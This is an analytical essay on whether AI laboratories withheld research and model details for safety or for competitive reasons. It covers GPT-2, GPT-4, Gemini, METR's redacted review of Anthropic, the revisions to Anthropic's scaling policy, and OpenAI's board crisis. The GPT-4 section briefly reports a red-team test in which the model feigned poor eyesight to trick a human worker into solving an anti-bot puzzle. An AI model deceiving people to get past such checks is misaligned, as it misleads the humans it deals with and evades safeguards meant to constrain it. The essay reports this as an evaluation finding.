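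On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to sue, and he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than that. Field (2026), in *Jury verdict Musk v. Altman OpenAI trial*, explains that this defeated two claims, and that the third failed because it depended on one of them. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case.

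Because the jurors found that Musk's claim came too late, they did not have to decide whether OpenAI's founders had made a binding promise or broken it. The finding does weaken any suggestion that the founders hid the matter from Musk all along, since it means he had known about it for more than three years. It does not show what early recruits and the public knew, as they were not parties to the case.

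Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. He would need to get this finding overturned before any court could decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI had broken it.

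## When laboratories withheld research, was the reason danger or competition?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, much as Sutskever had proposed in 2016. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter does not mention competition as a reason for publishing less, although the founders were already worried that their papers might help Google. That November, Jack Clark told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of publishing less.

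The charter's forecast suggests a way to tell the two motives apart. A laboratory worried about danger is likely to withhold methods that could hurt people but publish evidence of danger, such as bad results in safety tests, because people need it to protect themselves. It is also likely to become less secretive if the danger turns out to be small. A laboratory protecting its business is likely to withhold anything a competitor could copy, even if it is harmless, and to be slow to publish bad news about its own products.

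Both motives lead a laboratory to hide powerful methods, so outsiders can infer very little about its motive from a hidden method. They can learn more from how it handles bad news and information that is valuable but harmless.

### GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a model on grounds of danger in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, was a language model that could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes and immediately released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. It did not release the training data.

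In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

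Many AI researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Journalists had tried the full model before most scientists could, and newspapers announced that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and hindering anyone who wanted to reproduce it. OpenAI had called withholding the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

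Over the next nine months, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside research groups. A Cornell team found that readers thought the largest model's fake articles were only slightly more credible than the second-largest model's. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and cited this as one reason for releasing the two largest versions. It also mentioned the good uses people had found for the smaller ones.

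It is hard to say whether the original worry came true, because people who use a program to write fake reviews don't usually disclose it. The largest model may have been harmless all along, or the delay may have helped. But the delay did little to stop others from building the same model, since OpenAI had described its method in a paper from the start. In August, two graduate students from Brown University released their own copy of the largest model, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing. Staged release can fail much faster. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Twelve days later, somebody leaked the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it.

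Danger is still a better explanation than competition for OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI published the method, said what it was afraid of and gave the model away after finding little misuse. A company guarding a product would probably have kept both the method and the model. Critics have a stronger case that OpenAI exaggerated the danger than that it was protecting a product. OpenAI got a lot of attention in a year when it was looking for investors.

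### GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI published the size of its next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and the main sources of its training data, but it kept the model on its own computers and sold access. This let OpenAI cut off abusers and earn money, and it gave both as reasons.

By the time it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had far more to protect. ChatGPT had become a worldwide success in a few months, and Google was hurrying to catch up. (Anthropic had held back its first Claude the previous year, by its own account partly to avoid starting such a race.) OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives no details of the model's size, design, hardware, computing power, training data or training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It said it would share more with some third parties, who would advise it on how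 to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI did not say in the report which reason mattered more, but Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, although he expected this to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, because a sufficiently powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away.

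What OpenAI published is consistent with his account. It did release bad news about GPT-4, as its charter had led people to expect, and it could have left this out if it had wanted only to sell the model. Alongside the technical report, it issued a long "system card" describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. The card included examples of an early version helping with dangerous requests. It also described an exercise by outside testers, whose group later became METR, in which the model pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites.

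But some of what OpenAI withheld was not obviously dangerous. Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would not help anyone make a poison, though it could help a competitor estimate the cost of catching up. OpenAI had also copied a great deal of text for its training data without asking the owners, and *The New York Times* sued over this in December 2023. Fear of lawsuits would explain the silence about data at least as well as fear of catastrophe.

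Several companies matched GPT-4 within about a year. In July 2024 Meta released a model of roughly similar ability for anyone to download, along with a long paper describing its training. No catastrophe followed, so OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 probably did more to protect its lead than to keep anyone safe. This reasoning applies less to later models, which can do much more.

### Google DeepMind

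In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design on which OpenAI, a competitor, then built every GPT model. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. "Strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

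The newspaper's sources mostly described a commercial policy. They said the company had become more reluctant to approve papers that rivals could exploit, or that made its Gemini models look worse than their competitors. One said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. If these accounts are right, the rules restricted valuable methods and also some evidence of danger, which a safety policy would not restrict.

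Google DeepMind disputed part of this. A person close to the company said that it did not block papers on security flaws and regularly published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the problem. The company said it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. The day after the newspaper's report, it released a 145-page paper on making AGI safe, co-written by Shane Legg, so it had not stopped sharing safety research. Most of the specific complaints come from unnamed people, and outsiders cannot count the papers that never appeared. The six-month delay is easier to judge, because six months is a long time in a commercial race but would do little to contain a method that was dangerous in itself.

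In the same weeks, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the usual summary of what a model can do and how its maker has tested it. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on every significant new public model. It said that this release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model was generally available. A six-page card appeared on 16 April 2025, three weeks after the model's release on 25 March. Peter Wildeford, who later criticised Hassabis's plan for a standards body, complained that the card was sparse and weeks late, and that outsiders could not tell from it whether Google was keeping its promises.

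By the end of March anybody with a Google account could use the model for free, not just a few developers, so its experimental label was not a fair excuse. Google later disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning level, but not the level Google considered critical, in tests of how much it could help with cyberattacks. People needed this sort of information when the model was released.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

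Danger cannot explain this case, since Google had already released the model and was withholding only the results of the safety tests. But the delay was short, and Google eventually published the awkward cyberattack result. The company may have finished the model before it had written up the tests, and decided not to wait. That would mean it put competition ahead of disclosure, which is worse than disorganization but falls short of a plan to hide the results.

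### How fast is Anthropic improving its own models?

By 2026 some of the most important unpublished information was about the laboratories' own use of AI to do AI research, which might be the beginning of the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965.

Anthropic invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, to find out how far this had gone. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. Between August and October it spent 11 weeks studying internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

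Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement, which combines scores on many benchmarks, gives 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. Its rough guess was that AI assistance accounted for 80% of it by October.

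A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it is not. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
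2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers grows as before, the amount of work must rise by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times the old amount.

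Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster, but the estimate came from informal emoji polls in a chat program, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was causing the speed-up and its analysis of whether anything would soon slow progress. METR kept the right to say where the redactions were and whether its conclusions depended on them.

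METR's second complaint was about Anthropic's own report on the risks of its models, published in August, which METR could compare with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was just under 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

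The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond, sets a threshold at a factor of two. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained pace and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

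METR had also found fault with Anthropic's previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too badly framed to show much. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully replacing the researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence was not public.

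The August wording was a small understatement. Anthropic's best estimate was below two, and a writer shortening a long report might have kept the estimate and dropped the doubt. But protecting trade secrets does not justify the omission. Telling the public that the factor might already exceed two would not have taught competitors any method, and the published version had already disclosed that AI was speeding up the work. It is less clear what Anthropic gained. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news that it was improving its models faster might have pleased investors but alarmed regulators.

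Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety framework, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed. Anthropic had gone from "not yet" to yes within about three months. This makes METR's criticism look reasonable, although progress during those months could explain some of the change.

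The outside scrutiny also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a new model, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. METR had no such protection, yet it published two critical reviews in a year and Anthropic kept cooperating.

### Applying the test

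| Case | What the company withheld | What it did with evidence of danger | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The larger models, for up to nine months, and the training data | Published it | Danger |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Size, design, data and training method | Published much of it with the model | Mainly competition |
| DeepMind's papers, 2025 | "Strategic" papers, for six months | Blocked some, according to staff; the company disputes this | Competition |
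| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Safety documentation, for three weeks | Published it late | Haste |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 2026 | Most of the key evidence | Allowed an alarming conclusion, but had understated the speed-up in August | Unclear |

The Anthropic case is unclear because its stated reason involves both danger and competition. If faster AI progress is itself dangerous, as Dario Amodei argued in September when he called on the industry to slow down, then anything that helps a rival go faster is both an information hazard and a trade secret. Every valuable method would then count as dangerous, so the choice of which methods to withhold would not show whether a company was motivated by danger or competition.

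It may help to ask whether the company will show the information privately to people who could not use it to compete. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused by letter on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The letter does not mention METR's criticism of the August report.

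Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. A parliamentary committee does not train AI models, so giving it the material carries much less risk of accelerating a competitor than publishing it would, although Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks. A second refusal would therefore need a better reason than the first.

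Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and was willing to accept the redactions if there would otherwise be no report. But he wanted the US Congress to see everything, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena the company.

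## Why did people leave OpenAI to found Anthropic, and did they keep to what they said?

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice-president of research to start a competitor. His co-founders were six OpenAI colleagues: his sister Daniela, who was vice-president of safety and policy, the policy director Jack Clark, and the researchers Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least nine OpenAI employees had joined the two Amodeis by June 2021.

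The group had done some of OpenAI's most important work. In 2017 Dario Amodei and Brown helped to develop a way of training AI on human judgements. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT. In January 2020 four of the seven founders published a paper on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model will improve with more data, computing power and parameters. A company could use them to predict whether spending ten times as much on a model would produce a better one.

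They then led the work on GPT-3. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to increase the size more gradually, but OpenAI's other leaders backed him. He argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. He was again making the race argument, that a lead over competitors would give OpenAI time for safety. In June 2020 OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3.

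### Why they left

When Amodei left, OpenAI announced that he and his colleagues expected their new project to focus less on products and more on research. The founders have since explained their reasons mostly by describing what they wanted to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls believing that the danger depended heavily on the choices of the people building AI, so a careful company could make the whole industry safer by publishing its safety methods and setting an example that others would have to match. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

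The newspaper article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced the split to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. But Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that they had not left because of the Microsoft deal or because they opposed selling AI. He pointed out that he had built GPT-3 and helped to commercialise it. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

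His denial is consistent with a third account, that the trouble was how Sam Altman had handled the deal. Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the same book, reports that Amodei thought Altman had not been open about it and told people whatever would win their agreement. Amodei took the possibility of an AI catastrophe very seriously, so he saw this as a danger to humanity as well as a management problem. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by Amodei and Ilya Sutskever that the magazine's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both accusers became Altman's competitors. Hao also reports that some people judged Altman more kindly, as someone with the hard job of representing everyone's perspective at a divided company.

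Hao thinks the founders wanted power too. One person who left with Amodei told her that they were "on a clock", because scaling laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, and if they waited they might never be able to afford to train a competing model. The seven founders would have had less reason to hurry if they had wanted only to study safety.

The founders also became extremely rich. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million shares and that they have promised to give most of their wealth away. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports that shares were priced at $83 in the company's first public share sale, which made each stake worth about $20 billion. This wealth is poor evidence of what they wanted in 2020, when nobody could have counted on such a sum. The evidence that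 they wanted control is better. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. But anyone who feared an AI catastrophe and distrusted Altman would also have wanted control, so it is hard to separate ambition from concern about safety.

### The first announcement

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" that had raised $124 million. It planned to make large AI systems more reliable, easier to understand and easier to steer, and expected to focus on research at first. Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind investor who had long feared an AGI disaster, led the investment. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

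The announcement does not mention OpenAI, although it lists GPT-3 among the team's earlier research. The omission hid very little, since the *Financial Times* reported the split the same day. The announcement also does not mention extinction or any other catastrophe. A reader would have learned that Anthropic wanted AI to be reliable, an ordinary goal for any product, but might not have guessed that the founders feared a global disaster.

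The announcement mildly understated Anthropic's fears. Its first sentence includes the word "safety", it cites a 2016 paper on AI accidents that Amodei co-wrote, and the lead investor already knew about the dangers. But Anthropic did not publish a full account of its fears and strategy until March 2023, almost two years later, when it explained that its motto had been "show, don't tell".

### The argument for building what they feared

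That account was Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its main argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems get better in a predictable way as companies spend more computing power on them, and the amount going into the largest models has been growing tenfold a year. AI may therefore match or surpass people at most intellectual work, perhaps within a decade.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system behave well. A chess grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice cannot spot a grandmaster's. People may be equally unable to check a machine that is cleverer than they are.
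3. Researchers cannot solve this by thought alone. They would worry about problems that never arise and overlook some that do, so they need experiments.
4. The experiments have to use very large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods don't work on small ones. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow, and only a large model could provide convincing evidence that large models are dangerous.
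5. So the world needs an organisation that has frontier models and puts safety first.

The argument is strongest against MIRI's approach, which had produced little by then. It is weakest where it goes from needing to use large models to needing to build them. METR, for example, tests frontier models without training any. Anthropic answered that research alone is not enough, and that some organisation must also learn to put the latest safety methods into real products quickly. This is a reason to have at least one careful company, but it does not show that a company can stay careful while it competes.

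Anthropic admitted that its plan involved "a difficult trade-off". Building powerful models might speed up the arrival of the technology it feared, but too much caution would leave the people who cared most about safety studying obsolete systems. It called the choice a balancing act and offered no formula for making it.

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes, Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss anyone's incentives. Founders, employees and investors would all have enormous reasons to go faster, so a promise to resist needed much more justification. Amodei later answered that competition can also reward caution. He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is plausible, but it is his own testimony, and a company can copy an easy safety practice without slowing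 down.

Anthropic also promised that, until it had enough evidence to the contrary, it would act as though AI might be impossible to make safe. It said it would "sound the alarm" if it found that AI was that dangerous. Critics have asked what evidence would convince it. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that there would be no way to control the technology. In 2026 he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

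### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to Singh, the founders feared that releasing it would start a race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first. Singh reports that the founders have told investors they would be prepared to make the same decision again.

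This is the best evidence that they meant what they said, because Anthropic was a small company that needed money, and being first made ChatGPT a household name. A shortage of computers to run a popular product or doubts about whether the model was ready may also have contributed, and Anthropic did not publish its explanation until afterwards. But the decision agrees with what its leaders were telling people in private at the time.

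Anthropic began releasing Claude in 2023 because, it wrote, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid raising the standard competitors must beat, but it also means the least cautious company decides when everyone else releases.

### The promise not to push the frontier

The statements below describe Anthropic's intentions, and none of them rules out ever releasing the most capable model in the world. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new abilities. In an early public statement, one of its leaders said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other organisations, and should do its safety work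 on models reasonably close to the best.

The private statements seem to have gone further. Moskovitz, an early investor, understood Anthropic to have a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen formed the same impression from talking to Amodei in late October 2022. As Branwen remembered it, Anthropic would build and study models as good as any in the world, or better, but would release only "second-best models" and wait for somebody else to go first. One critic of the company has reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another investor, had the same understanding.

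By the spring of 2023, Anthropic was planning a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI then available, according to an investor presentation obtained by TechCrunch. It expected to spend $1 billion developing the model over 18 months. The plan did not break the promise as Branwen understood it, because Anthropic could have kept the model private. But in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as an advance on the best existing models. That October it became the first large AI company to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself, though the early version worked poorly. Its later releases have regularly advanced the frontier.

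Some employees replied that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to not pushing the frontier, and that this was only what it was generally trying to do at the time. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in March 2024 that the company had replaced its earlier approach to releases with a formal safety policy, and would now build and release models "only within the confines of" that policy.

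Anthropic probably did have such a policy and later dropped it. At least two people heard nearly the same thing, and what Anthropic did in 2022 and 2023 fits their account. It held back the first Claude, and its next two releases were weaker than GPT-4. But no recording or written promise has come to light, Branwen was recalling a conversation from more than a year before, and an investor could have mistaken a hope for a guarantee.

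Holding back may have looked pointless once several competitors were racing anyway, and that can be a good reason for a company to change its policy. But people had given Anthropic money, or gone to work there, partly because they thought it would not race, so it owed them a clear announcement that its policy had changed. Instead, they had to work it out from a product launch.

### The pledge to pause

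Hubinger's formal policy was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023 as the first safety framework of its kind. Its promises were conditional. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

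Anthropic revised the policy repeatedly. The changes that matter most here are:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It dropped the promise to plan for a pause | None in its list of changes |
| March 2025 | It would no longer define the tests for the next level of danger before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
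| May 2025 | Its security no longer had to stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by customers was likelier |
| February 2026 | It removed the general pledge to pause | One company cannot make the industry safe by itself |
| July 2026 | It narrowed the definition of AI that dangerously speeds up AI research | The threshold was hard to define |

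Critics noticed that the March 2025 promise had already disappeared from the policy the previous October. The change in May came a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the stricter security. Anthropic's argument about insiders may be right, but it should expect suspicion for relaxing the standard just before it had to meet it.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) explained the largest change. It had hoped that its tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, and that governments would then act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments were more interested in economic growth. A company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need, such as protection from the world's best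 state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

It also listed successes: OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and the policy had led Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. In a blunter statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation.

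Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Daniela Amodei, gave the fullest defence. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy included a warning that it might do so if competitors did not make similar promises. He had never expected companies to pause voluntarily, and had hoped mainly that such policies would improve safeguards and lead to laws. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the policy, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

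One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did exactly that. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the old version as committing Anthropic to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

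Karnofsky's account of the timing is the most awkward part of his defence. He says Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that within two years their models would reach the abilities at which the old policy required protection from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or limiting the models' use so severely that it came to much the same thing. So Anthropic removed the pledge when it could see that the pledge might soon stop it from building new models.

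Anthropic could have used an escape clause that METR suggested in 2023, when it promoted such policies with Karnofsky's help. Under that clause, a careful company whose rivals refused to slow down could continue, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was too strong, because the evidence of danger is likely to stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic did announce its new policy openly, and it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Still, the escape clause would have preserved what was most useful to the public, a clear warning when the company decided to go ahead anyway.

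Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which remained current in December, still requires the company to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make that argument, and that Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. A company in a close race will seldom have either kind of evidence. In other cases Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

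These changes began to matter within nine months of Anthropic removing the pledge, when it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both can be true, because the announcement was not based on current models. The old and new thresholds differ in detail, but the old policy would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The new one mainly requires it to carry out its own security and monitoring plans and let outsiders review its risk reports.

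On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and make its models harder to steal, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident.

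In practice this is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023. Mowshowitz had concluded from its October prospectus that it would not slow down alone, so it did more than he expected. But the delay is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors apparently did not think six weeks would cost much.

### Did the founders start the race?

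More than 100 protesters, including former employee Jacob Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Some critics argue that Anthropic's founders had made the danger from AI much worse before they started the company.

In 2019 and 2020, few organisations were willing to spend as much on a language model as OpenAI. Anthropic's future founders worked out that the spending would produce better models, published the scaling laws, and confirmed them with GPT-3. According to Hao's book, GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same, but most managers refused until ChatGPT appeared. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an uncertain project. If this is right,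 the claim that someone else would have built these models anyway was much weaker in 2019 than the founders assumed. By founding Anthropic, they then gave OpenAI another strong competitor.

The best reply is that without the Amodeis, the same discovery might have come a few years later anyway. Google had published the transformer, chips were getting cheaper, and Sutskever and Alec Radford were already working on larger language models at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who worked with the Amodeis at OpenAI, has also argued that a delay could have been dangerous, because companies would have kept accumulating faster chips and the first people to discover scaling could have made a much larger and more sudden jump in capability. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than all the extra safety research a slower pace would have allowed. Critics answer that the rush to build large models also made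 manufacturers produce far more chips.

The reply is more convincing for the founding of Anthropic than for GPT-3. By 2021 the scaling laws were public, and OpenAI was going to build larger models whether or not the Amodeis stayed. Their departure took experienced people away from a laboratory they distrusted, and Anthropic's safety framework gave its competitors something to copy. Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In 2022 Anthropic had dealt with this tension by letting another company go first. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

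## What did companies keep from their boards and from the public?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). A nonprofit still controlled the company then, and its directors were supposed to put the public good ahead of profit, but they depended largely on Altman to tell them what was going on. Directors have a clearer claim than the public to know whether a company is following its own safety rules.

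The announcement gave no examples. Four directors had decided to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. They told almost nobody beforehand and explained little afterwards, so rumours spread. Within a week Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery that might threaten humanity, but a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days, wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. More than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return, and he was back within five days.

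### Toner's examples

Toner gave the first detailed public account on a TED podcast in May 2024. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright.

For example, Toner said the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to any suggestion that Altman hid a dangerous new technology, but a weaker one to the complaint that he didn't tell the directors about a public launch.

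Toner also said that Altman never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, although he constantly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. He gave up control of it in 2024. The directors needed to know about this possible conflict of interest, but it did not concern the dangers of AI.

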